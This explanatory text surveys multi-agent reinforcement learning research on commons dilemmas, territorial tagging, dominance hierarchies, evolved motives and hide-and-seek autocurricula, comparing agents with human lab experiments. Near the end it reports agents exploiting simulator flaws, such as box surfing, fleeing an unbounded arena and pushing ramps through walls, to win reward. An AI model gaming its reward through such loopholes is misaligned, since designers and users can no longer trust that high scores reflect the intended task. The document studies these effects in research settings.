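In a hypothetical patch of ten sites, all close enough to affect one another's regrowth, eight apples leave two sites empty, and the patch grows 0.2 apples per step. With five apples it grows 0.5 per step, its maximum. With two apples, the eight empty sites together grow only 0.08 per step, and with none, nothing regrows for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent alone on the patch could keep it at five apples and pick about 500 in an episode, whereas stripping it would yield ten.

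Agents strip such a patch because of competition from their neighbours, not impatience. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady half apple per step is worth about 50 apples now, while clearing what is left yields only five. But if the neighbours will take those five anyway, an agent that holds back gains nothing. Economists have long predicted that self-interested users will deplete such a resource, because each keeps all of what it takes and bears only a share of the damage.

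Perolat and colleagues first put one agent alone on a small map, where careless picking could destroy the supply. The agent learned a route close to the best sustainable one. They then moved to a larger map, designed so that one agent could not clear it but several easily could.

### Four measures of a group

In a mixed game, one agent's score is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the group.

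| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | reward the whole group collects per step | 600 apples in 1,000 steps give 0.6 |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all earn the same, 1/12 if one of twelve takes everything |
| Sustainability | average step at which agents collect their apples | about 500 for an even harvest, about 100 if it all comes evenly in the first 200 steps |
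| Peace | average number of agents in play, not sitting out a tag | 12 if nobody tags anyone |

For agents with total rewards R₁ to R_N, equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Two agents with 30 and 10 apples differ by 20. The double sum counts that difference twice, which gives 40, and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 40 = 160, so E is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75.

Peace is a better measure of conflict than the count of shots in Gathering, because shots that hit no one do not affect it. But a group would still score as perfectly peaceful if an agent guarded its ground so well that nobody came near.

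### Naivety, collapse and recovery

Training on the large map went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, lasted until about episode 900. The agents started with random moves and picked apples when they came across them, then gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no benefit in tagging and soon gave it up, so peace rose. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode, and the group's total harvest was close to its highest level in training.

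Then, from about episode 900, the agents harvested so fast that the apples had no time to regrow. At the worst point, the orchard was bare about 500 steps into the episode. Although each agent had become better at picking apples, their combined harvesting left all of them with fewer, and the group collected less than half as many as when its members moved at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned to tag rivals when apples were very scarce and take the apples those rivals would have eaten. Tagging then spread to situations with more and more apples. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their level before the collapse. Tagging helped because an agent sitting out a tag cannot pick apples. If, for illustration, each of the twelve agents were tagged ten times in an episode, each would miss 250 steps, and on average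 only nine would be harvesting at any moment.

Perolat and colleagues checked this by repeating the experiment with the beam switched off. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended. Fighting therefore served as a crude form of rationing, although no agent was rewarded for preserving the orchard and each tagged others for its own benefit.

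### Did the aggression outlast the scarcity?

The spread of tagging from bare ground to fuller orchards resembles one step in the evolutionary account of ambition, in which a behaviour arises under hardship and survives into better times. But the hardship had not really gone away. Apples were plentiful in the naive phase because the agents were clumsy, and after the recovery because the agents kept tagging each other. The run without the beam suggests that apples would have become scarce again if the tagging had stopped.

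An agent can also benefit here from attacking a rival while apples are plentiful, whereas in Gathering removing a rival gains nothing once there are more apples than both agents can pick. Suppose a patch holds five apples and a rival is about to take one. Taking it would lower the chance of regrowth on each empty site from 0.1 to 0.05, so nearby agents would lose future apples as well as the one eaten. An agent that has learned to value those later apples has a reason to shoot the rival before the patch runs low.

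Other explanations would fit too. Practice may have made tagging easier, so that it became worthwhile for smaller gains. Or the networks may have learned to tag when apples were scarce and kept doing so in similar-looking surroundings with more apples, even if it no longer helped. One could test these explanations by freezing the trained agents, putting them in an orchard where apples return on a timer however many the agents pick, and counting the tags. Letting the agents learn again there would show how quickly the tagging faded. Perolat and colleagues did not run this test, but their result shows that the number of apples in view does not by itself determine how agents behave. Early in training, agents stopped tagging when apples were plentiful, but they resumed tagging among plentiful apples after their neighbours had become skilled harvesters.

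### Holding ground

If one agent could keep the others off a patch, it would get the whole benefit of its own restraint. To see whether agents would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve. The armed agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and tag intruders. The researchers had not programmed this territorial behavior, but they had made it possible by giving the beam to only one agent. That agent collected more apples than the others and kept a healthy stock inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents ranged more widely and generally stripped the rest of the map.

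They then armed everyone and changed the ground instead. Four new maps had the following layouts:

- separate regions with walls and one entrance each;
- the same, but with apples packed closer together in one corner region, where they therefore grew back faster;
- regions with two extra entrances each, which are harder to guard;
- the same apples with no interior walls.

Rewards were more unequal when it was easier to shut others out. This fits Brown's idea of economic defendability, since a single entrance makes a region easier to defend and richer resources make it more worth defending. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the reward for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up when one region was richer.

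Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its later rewards. That agent could simply have been lucky early on. But on the maps with several entrances or no walls, the early leader kept no advantage, so choosing an agent this way does not by itself produce a lasting lead.

The map resets after every episode, so the leader's lasting advantage came from a difference in what the agents had learned, not from stored apples. A likely reason is that an agent shut out of the rich corner gets little practice at holding it, so one agent's early success would make its later success more likely. Perolat and colleagues did not test that mechanism. The advantage belongs to one network within one training run and does not show a general wish to dominate. The experiment also does not show whether the leader would seek out the best ground on an unfamiliar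 map.

### Why everyone ends up tagging

Because a two-by-two payoff table cannot describe a game with twelve players, Perolat and colleagues used a kind of graph that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973 for situations where a person's payoff depends on how many others make the same choice. The graph plots average reward against the number of agents that do not tag, with one curve for taggers, one for non-taggers and one for everyone. If the taggers' curve always lies above the non-taggers' curve, tagging is dominant, which means that an agent does better by tagging whatever the others do.

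After 3,000 episodes, the only stable outcome among self-interested agents was for all twelve to tag, but the group as a whole did best with seven non-taggers and five taggers. Even then, the taggers earned more than the non-taggers, and each non-tagger could have gained by switching to tagging.

The same graph looked different after 500 episodes, when replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the rewards of all the other agents, including taggers. By 3,000 episodes, the agents' learning had changed these payoffs. Once more than five agents were non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. Plausibly, taggers defending territory gain from having one fewer rival who tags, while non-taggers have to share what is left with one more agent.

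### People in the same kind of orchard

The commons game is based on laboratory experiments in which groups of five people moved figures around a screen and collected tokens for money. The tokens grew back faster next to other tokens and not at all on cleared ground. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) ran 33 such groups through six four-minute periods. A group that held back could collect about 665 tokens in a period from a starting stock of 210. When people could neither talk nor fine each other, they cleared the screen in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the second and third periods. The agents also did worse with practice between episodes 900 and 1,500.

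In some periods the participants could exchange text messages beforehand, and many groups agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time to let them multiply. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues estimate that communication added about 92 tokens to a group's harvest in a period, against a base of roughly 300. Groups that had talked in the first three periods still had good harvests after the researchers shut off the chat.

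Fines alone did not help. Participants could pay one token to take two from someone else, and they did, but the groups harvested no more than before. People fined without explanation could not tell whether they had harvested too fast, in the wrong place or too much, and they did not change their behavior afterwards. Participants who had talked did slow down when fined. About one in ten fined participants fined back, and groups that had used fines alongside talk cooperated less once both were gone.

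This makes the agents' recovery look less like human self-government. The agents' beam works without conveying a message because it removes a harvester for 25 steps, whereas a fine takes money but leaves the harvester on the field. Perolat and colleagues argue that the beam is the more realistic punishment, since it acts inside the game and not only on the score. But the beam also protects the orchard whether or not any agent learns from it, so its success owes a good deal to the designers' choice of punishment.

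People also divided up the ground, but by agreement. Janssen and Ostrom (2008), in *TURFS in the lab*, found that groups who could talk face to face made informal rules to split the space and slow the harvest. People who had experienced private plots in an earlier experiment made effective rules one round sooner than newcomers, but they tended to copy the plots they knew. Newcomers came up with a wider variety of rules.

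In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), participants in groups of five could each pay 50 tokens to divide the screen into private plots, and the division took effect if at least three paid. Nine of 20 groups adopted the rule. These groups collected 278 tokens per person in that round, compared with 178 in groups that had voted it down, and their tokens lasted 290 seconds instead of 86. The computer caught only one theft in ten. People stole about 16 tokens each on average, mostly along the borders and more often where the neighbour's plot was fuller, but about 30 percent never stole. They did not tend to steal from people who had stolen from them.

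When the researchers removed the plots again, these groups kept part of their gain, collecting 1,002 tokens in the last round compared with 892 in the first. But the shares had become more unequal, because people who had voted for the plots tended to keep holding back and those who had voted against them took advantage of it. The agents' orchard also produced inequality, but there the winners excluded others by force.

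How much people can see of each other also matters. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, Janssen (2013) let some groups see only the six cells around their own figure. In the first period these groups collected more than groups that saw the whole screen, perhaps because people took longer to notice others grabbing and join in, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Once the groups could talk, limited sight made it harder for them to set up rules that worked. The agents also see only part of the map, and they don't remember which neighbour held back.

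Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a commons, without bargaining or reasoning about others' thoughts. Their results support this if success only means that apples remain at the end of the episode. The agents do less well if equality and peace also count, and the people who could talk to each other managed their commons without force or thousands of rounds of practice.

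### The same orchard in later test suites

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes three standard maps of the commons game in its collection of multi-agent games. In the open map, any agent can reach any patch. In the closed map, apples lie in rooms that one agent can defend. In the partnership map, a room takes two agents to defend, so each has to rely on the other to guard the doors and not overpick.

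*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt these maps to run much faster and varied the weight each agent gave to the others' rewards. The weight in the table below is how much an apple collected by another agent counts relative to one the agent collects itself. At 0 the agents are purely selfish, and at 1 they all try to maximize the same total reward.

| Average return by weight on others' apples | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
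|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

On every map, selfish agents collected at most about a fifth as much as fully sharing agents, which agrees with the collapse that Perolat and colleagues saw. A little concern for others left the harvest almost unchanged on the open map but more than doubled it on the closed one. Guo and colleagues explain that restraint is harder where nothing divides the space. More concern is not always better. With a different method of making agents altruistic, some left so many apples for others that the group harvested less.

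These figures don't show the recovery through fighting. Agents on the closed map could zap intruders, yet the selfish ones still ended with poor harvests. This might be because apples in *SocialJax* grow back at most half as fast as in the 2017 game, or because the agents see less of the map and use another learning method. In the main training runs they also share a single network, so no agent can learn exclusion before the others do. Until someone varies these differences one at a time, it is safer to treat the collapse as the robust result and the recovery through fighting as a result seen under one set of conditions.

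Guo and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams, with selfishly trained agents as defectors and agents trained on the common reward as cooperators. They found fear without greed, the pattern of the Stag Hunt. On the open map, a single defector did severe damage because it took the last apple in patch after patch while the cooperators held back even more. One defector did less damage on the closed map because, after emptying one room, it had to find its way into the other.

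In the experiments above, agents play with neighbours they trained with or whose type the experimenter chose. Melting Pot was built mainly to test how agents behave among strangers, a weakness that the laser-tag experiments of Lanctot and colleagues had already exposed. Its designers train a separate population, keep it out of the tested agents' training, and then mix the two on a map the tested agents know. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and meet a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority, often among agents with established conventions that the visitors would have to notice and follow. Another test fills the map with copies of one policy to see how an agent would fare if everyone behaved as it does. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also uses maps the agents know, so that the test measures how they handle unfamiliar agents.

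Across the collection's more than 80 test situations, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own. The open orchard shows how this could happen. An agent that has only lived among restrained neighbours has learned to leave apples standing, and if a single stranger then eats them all, the agent is worse off for its restraint. Leibo and colleagues also propose measuring how much the strangers earn and how unequal their earnings are, because a newly arrived population could score well by impoverishing everyone around it.

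## Agents given ranks, growing populations or inherited motives

Several experiments each give learning agents one of three features that the orchard games lack: lasting ranks, growing numbers or inherited motives.

### A pecking order among six agents

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents on a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode the agents pair off at random, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. A hawk that meets a dove gets 5 points and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each. An agent sees only an index number that identifies its opponent. Each agent has its own network, trains only with the same five others, and gets no reward for rank itself.

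An agreed order would raise the agents' average score. If all six played hawk equally often and none could gain by changing, each would play hawk about 38 percent of the time and lose an average of 0.77 points per round. When one agent in each pair reliably gives way, the pair earns 3 points, an average of 1.5 each.

Rachum and colleagues measure agent A's aggressiveness towards agent B by how often A plays hawk against B. A dominates B if its aggressiveness towards B exceeds B's towards A by more than 0.55. A hierarchy is the set of these relations across all 15 pairs of agents.

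All 300 groups settled into a hierarchy. They produced 248 different hierarchies, so chance largely decided which agent ranked highest. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If an independent coin toss had settled each pair's relation, about 98 percent would have contained one. The pairs must therefore influence one another, plausibly because each agent uses one network against all its opponents, so learning to play hawk against one makes it more likely to play hawk against the others. Biologists describe a similar "winner effect" in animals.

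The order depends on agents recognizing their opponents. The gaps in aggressiveness shrank as the researchers more often replaced the opponent's index number with a random one.

A dominance hierarchy can also outlast its members. Rachum and colleagues moved some agents from a settled group into a new group of untrained ones and let the newcomers learn. With two veterans and four newcomers, the newcomers reproduced about 80 percent of the dominance relations among the agents they replaced, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Rank goes with an agent's index number, so the veterans play hawk against any newcomer that has a former subordinate's number, and a newcomer that fights back loses 10 points. The veterans probably fix the order of newcomers that rank on opposite sides of one of them. If two veterans fixed only those pairs and the other pairs fell either way, the match would average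 75 percent.

The researchers also compared the agents with hens and mice. In groups of twelve, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of cycles, among both agents and mice. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that best matched the mice, and middle ranks are more likely to be part of cycles in any imperfect order because they have near neighbours on both sides. The similarity is therefore weak evidence of shared causes.

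### Did the agents want rank?

Higher-ranked agents score more in Chicken Coop. In an order without cycles, the top agent averages 5 points per round, the average falls by 1.4 with each step down, and the bottom agent averages −2. But the points agents can win or lose explain their behaviour without any desire for rank. A subordinate facing a committed hawk loses 2 points by yielding and 10 by fighting, so it yields. Its superior gets 5 points by playing hawk and nothing by playing dove, so it keeps playing hawk.

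An agent might accept losses now to gain rank later. A subordinate scores 8 points less from a failed challenge than from yielding. If the superior eventually learned to yield, the challenger would score 7 points more in every later meeting than before, so repeated challenges could increase its total reward. These agents cannot learn to make this trade-off, because each episode lasts one round and they count rewards only within it. Rachum and colleagues suggest that methods that let an agent account for its rivals' learning could produce such dominance-seeking, but they did not test any. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another, but this does not show that any agent sought the change.

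Other work uses the word "hierarchy" to describe agents that are not competing. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) trained agents to push a box together and ranked them by how much their behaviour depended on one another's. Agents that share one goal can therefore end up in unequal roles, so an unequal structure alone is poor evidence of rivalry.

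### Populations that follow reward

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise, which makes resources scarce again. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of this into training. Their agents belong to species and live on islands, each of which is a separate copy of the same game. All members of a species share one policy network. Training repeats five steps:

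1. Each species has a set of shares, which give the chance that one of its members lands on each island.
2. The program draws an island for every individual from these shares.
3. The individuals play an episode, and the species' network learns from the experience of all its members.
4. The program averages the reward that the species' members earned on each island. This average is the species' fitness there.
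5. It raises the species' share on islands where fitness was high and lowers it elsewhere.

In symbols, the share of island i is μᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ), and the fifth step changes the weight wᵢ by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α μᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), with fᵢ = φᵢ − η log μᵢ

where φᵢ is fitness on the island, f̄ is the average of f weighted by the shares, and α sets the speed. The term with η favours thinly populated islands and so keeps a few individuals everywhere. Suppose a species splits evenly between two islands and earns 10 on one and 4 on the other. With α at 0.1, the weights move to 0.15 and −0.15, and the better island's share rises from 50 to about 57 percent. The next episode there is more crowded, so a policy that worked before may now earn less.

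In a game called Clamity, an agent starts as a free-swimming larva and can settle once, after which it grows a shell and filters food for the rest of the 250 steps. A shell that touches another agent's shell stops feeding. Patches rich in food lie more than ten steps from the start. Unless a lone agent happens to reach one, it gets more reward by settling sooner, so agents trained alone settled immediately and never found the patches. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for encountering what it failed to predict, they found the patches only occasionally. Agents trained on crowded islands spread out to avoid one another's shells and found the patches, and they still swam straight to a patch when tested alone.

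Crowding was a major reason the agents found the patches. Agents in groups with a fixed size of 32 also found them, but less consistently, and later went back to settling immediately. The changing population seems to have made the discovery more reliable. The shortage of space also led agents to spread out. They could not fight over it because the rules gave them no weapon, unlike in Gathering, where agents shot each other when apples were scarce.

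A second game, Allelopathy, combines population pressure with a division of labour. Shrubs of different types hold back one another's growth, and an agent gets more reward per shrub the longer it sticks to one type, so a specialist benefits from neighbours who clear away the other type. Four species with 240 individuals apiece got more reward, in total and per individual, than one species of 960. Leibo and colleagues explain that a single network has to hold both specialisms and choose between them, whereas separate species can drift into different roles. The result was similar when one type of shrub gave up to 250 points and the other at most 8, so that the two kinds of specialist needed each other but one did far better.

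Each species keeps a fixed total number of individuals to limit computation, so its population can grow on one island only by shrinking on others. This is not growth in the Malthusian sense, and the researchers compare it to migration. No species dies out or replaces another, so the experiment adds the pressure of growing numbers but not the selection between family lines that the evolutionary account of ambition depends on.

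### Envy and guilt by design

Experimenters can also change what an agent wants. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N agents, agent i values its reward rᵢ as

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

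where each sum runs over the other agents. The first penalty applies when others have more, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to envy. The second applies when the agent has more than others, which they compare to guilt. Their best settings were 5 for α and 0.05 for β. Take five agents, one of which has 20 apples while the others have 10. An envious agent with 10 subtracts 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 and ends at −2.5. A guilty agent with 20 subtracts 0.05/4 × 40 = 0.5 and ends at 19.5. Because apples arrive at different moments, the agents in the orchard compare running totals in which older rewards fade.

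Hughes and colleagues tried these motives in two games. Harvest is a five-agent version of the regrowing orchard. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from a river, which earns nothing. The beam now takes 50 points from its target and 1 from its user, instead of removing the target. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to sustain the apples. It fined those who took too much, and they learned restraint, but the group lost much of its reward to fines. Guilt helped only slightly. In Cleanup, by contrast, two agents in a group of five guilty ones came to clean the river regularly. Envy did not help there because a fine does not make cleaning more attractive. Most of the group had to be guilty, since a selfish neighbour can exploit guilty agents.

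The envy or guilt penalty also helped because it came almost at once, whereas a selfish agent has trouble connecting an apple it takes now with a bare orchard hundreds of steps later. Delaying the penalty removed its benefit.

A smaller test isolates the motive. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples, and the poorer one can press a button that removes the richer one's remaining apples. Selfish agents never pressed it, because it brought them no reward, but envious agents did. The envious agents acted on relative standing without any external reward for doing so, and in that respect their motive is closer to ambition than anything in Gathering. But the researchers built this motive into the agents, and it disappears once the two have equal amounts. An agent with a negative β would also be rewarded for being ahead, so its motive would not stop at equality.

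### Rewards that evolve in Capture the Flag

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts AI research, where an engineer supplies the reward function, with biology, where researchers trace an animal's motives to evolution. A few experiments imitate evolution with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns by trial and error to satisfy its motives. The outer loop compares agents by some other measure of success, copies the motives of the better ones and alters them slightly.

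Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play a capture-the-flag video game. In each five-minute game, two teams of two try to carry the enemy's flag back to their own base, and tagging an opponent sends it back to its base. Agents rewarded only for the final result, after 4,500 actions, learned nothing, so the researchers gave each agent private rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the enemy score.

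The inner loop trained 30 agents, each on its own private rewards, in matches with and against agents of similar skill. The outer loop periodically estimated how likely a team of copies of one agent was to beat a team of copies of another. The agent less likely to win could then receive a copy of the other's network, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied setting, with a few exceptions, had a 5 percent chance of moving up or down by 20 percent. The agent then played 1,000 games before the outer loop could change it again.

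The agents' reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy score both doubled. Defence of the home base became more common over the same period. The evolved rewards also helped in a test where two agents fetched flags without opponents. Agents with evolved rewards brought home 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for otherwise identical agents trained on the game's standard points. The full system, which also had a more elaborate memory, captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players.

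This has the same structure as the evolutionary account. Agents were selected for winning, but they learned to value tags, and each tag earned a private reward whether or not the tag helped the team. The outer loop had much less freedom than natural selection, though, because the designers chose the 13 events and gave each one a positive or negative sign. Changing a weight by 20 percent cannot reverse its sign, so selection could strengthen or weaken the reward for tagging but could not have created it.

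### Whom selection brings together

Hughes and colleagues had left open whether evolution would produce fair-minded agents by itself. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied this in the same two orchard games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Each agent had a reward network with two hidden units that turned the recent harvests of all five players into a bonus or penalty. The agent learned from its apples plus this private reward. The evolutionary outer loop scored it only on apples minus fines, so a private reward spread only if it led to behaviour that raised this score.

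When the 50 agents met at random and each had its own reward network, the evolved motives were mostly selfish. In Cleanup, the groups did no better than agents with no private rewards, which ended near zero. In Harvest, they did somewhat better than the roughly 400 points a group gets by picking as fast as it can. Brown's argument about traits that help everyone applies here, because an agent that cleans the river feeds all five players but picks fewer apples itself, so evolution copies its idle partners instead.

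Two changes reversed this result. In the first, the researchers ranked the agents by recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank, so cleaners played with other cleaners. The groups did very well, though sorted agents without reward networks did no better than before. The sorting also depended on a reliable measure of cooperation, which the experimenters supplied and real populations often lack.

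The second change kept the groups random but gave all five players the same reward network for the episode. The outer loop still scored each policy by its own harvest, but scored the reward network by the whole group's harvest. This worked as well as both sorting and the hand-built inequity aversion. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads because groups that hold it prosper.

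The motives that evolved also depended on the game. In Cleanup, it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign, which the researchers interpreted as a more complex preference that guards against overharvesting.

| Experiment | Who plays together | What selection scores | Motives it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
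| Capture the Flag | agents of similar skill, in two teams | the team's wins | more reward for tagging, more dislike of enemy scores |
| Orchard games, random groups | any five agents | each agent's own harvest | mostly selfish ones |
| Orchard games, sorted groups | five similarly cooperative agents | each agent's own harvest | cooperative ones |
| Orchard games, shared motive | any five agents with one reward network | the group's harvest, for the motive | cooperative ones |

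Selection over motives can thus favour cooperation as well as rivalry, depending on what is scored and which agents meet. Two of the arrangements score the group's results. The orchard has no rival group, so a motive that helps the group can be peaceful towards everyone. In Capture the Flag, one team's gain is the other's loss, and the motives that grew stronger were hostile to the opposing team. Both experiments are small compared with natural selection, with populations of 30 and 50 and motives made up of a handful of numbers. Wang and colleagues also let every agent see exactly what the others had earned, which people can rarely do.

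### Kinship and an open list of motives

Natural selection can also favour help to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a string of genes and a reward that adds to its own payoff every other agent's payoff, weighted by the fraction of genes the two share. In their main experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, played Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. An agent gains by cooperating when c is less than b times the shared fraction, which matches a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s. If b is 2.5 times c, the shared fraction must exceed 0.4, so an agent helps one that shares four of its six genes and exploits one that shares two. The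 trained agents followed this rule, and without the added reward all of them defected.

Partial kinship allows alliances that fixed teams do not. At the same threshold, agent A can share four genes with each of B and C, while B and C share only two with each other. A then cooperates with both, and they defect against each other. This measure gives higher relatedness than the biological kinship in Hamilton's rule, which counts only similarity above the population's average. Two random strings of two-valued genes match at half their places on average, so an agent helps an average stranger whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost.

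The genes in this experiment stay fixed and the researchers wrote the reward, so nothing evolves. Rosseau and colleagues propose scarce resources and changing populations as next steps. They say earlier work by Abrantes and colleagues showed that agents can learn to survive and reproduce in teams whose numbers change, but they doubt that it demonstrated alliances beyond fixed teams.

Selection in Capture the Flag was limited to a fixed set of motives, but in *Habitats* (2026) new motives need not come from a list drawn up by the designers. The agents' reward functions are written as computer code. A planner model receives the code, the agents' performance and a list of survivors, and decides how to produce the next generation of reward functions. It can combine two parents, make a small change to one or start afresh. Unlike natural selection, this process has a planner instructed to steer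 the population by measures of quality and diversity, so the motives that spread would reflect those instructions as well as the agents' own success.

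## Hide-and-seek and StarCraft: agents trained by playing each other

In Capture the Flag and the orchard games with inherited motives, selection changed what the agents valued. In hide-and-seek and StarCraft II, the goal stays the same throughout training, but each agent plays against others that are also learning, so an improvement on one side makes the game harder for the other.

### How opponents set each other problems

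A player who practises alone can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of Go, in which one person places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after finding it the player has nothing left to discover. Adding a second player who puts white stones in the way turns this into real Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

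In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to teach a difficult skill. Leibo and colleagues use the word autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another. If agent A finds a strategy that beats agent B, B's usual policy earns less reward than before, so ordinary learning moves B towards something else. If B finds a counter-strategy, A's strategy stops working in turn. Neither agent needs to be curious or give up reward to explore, because its old policy no longer does well. Researchers also don't have to build a new environment each time the agents master the old one.

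Self-play does not guarantee that the challenges keep getting harder. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock gives way to one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again, and nobody improves even though every switch is a sensible response. Forgetting can also cause this kind of cycling. An agent that practises only against its latest rival may lose the ability to beat an old one, whose strategy can then return. For this reason, as Leibo and colleagues note, successful self-play systems usually train against a large and varied set of earlier policies as well as the newest one.

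### The rules of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) sets up an autocurriculum in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, two movable ramps, and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them long. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns points. After that, each hider gains 1 point per step while all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight, and loses 1 point per step while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other reward is a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

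An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab and drag a nearby object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents get no reward for touching, moving or locking objects. Unlike the agents in Gathering, they have a memory, and they discount future rewards less, with a discount factor of 0.998 instead of 0.99. At the first step of an episode, a reward that arrives at the end of the preparation phase counts for 0.83 of its full value, compared with 0.38 under Gathering's discount factor.

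One network controls every agent, and its input includes the agent's role. Hiders and seekers therefore share the same policy and compete only within an episode. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the agents went through the same stages but needed more experience.

### Six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy

| Stage | Side that adapts | Approximate episodes of training |
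|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start |
| Fort building | hiders | 25 million |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million |
| Surf defence | hiders | later still |

At first the hiders run away clumsily and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders use the preparation phase to drag boxes together or against a wall, lock them in place and hide inside. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learn to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. After only another 10 million episodes, the hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before they build.

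Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But after 380 million total episodes, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because the simulator lets an agent apply force to itself even when it is not touching the ground, so if it grips the box underneath it, the box moves with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their fort.

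The counts are approximate. In a separate timing of the standard set-up, agents took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours on a large computing system, to learn ramp defence.

Hiders have limited time to complete the final defence, and larger teams get more of it done. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider did. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence, and Baker and colleagues think this is because smaller teams often ran out of time.

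Box surfing was one of several ways in which the agents used flaws in the simulated world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, describes an early version of the game in which the arena had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards for ever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The game's designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Later, hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle passed through the wall and disappeared from the game. These exploits increased reward just as fort building did, and the agents could not tell which the designers would welcome.

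### What the sequence depended on

The six stages appeared reliably only when the surroundings varied from episode to episode. Baker and colleagues removed the variation step by step:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting places | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
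| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

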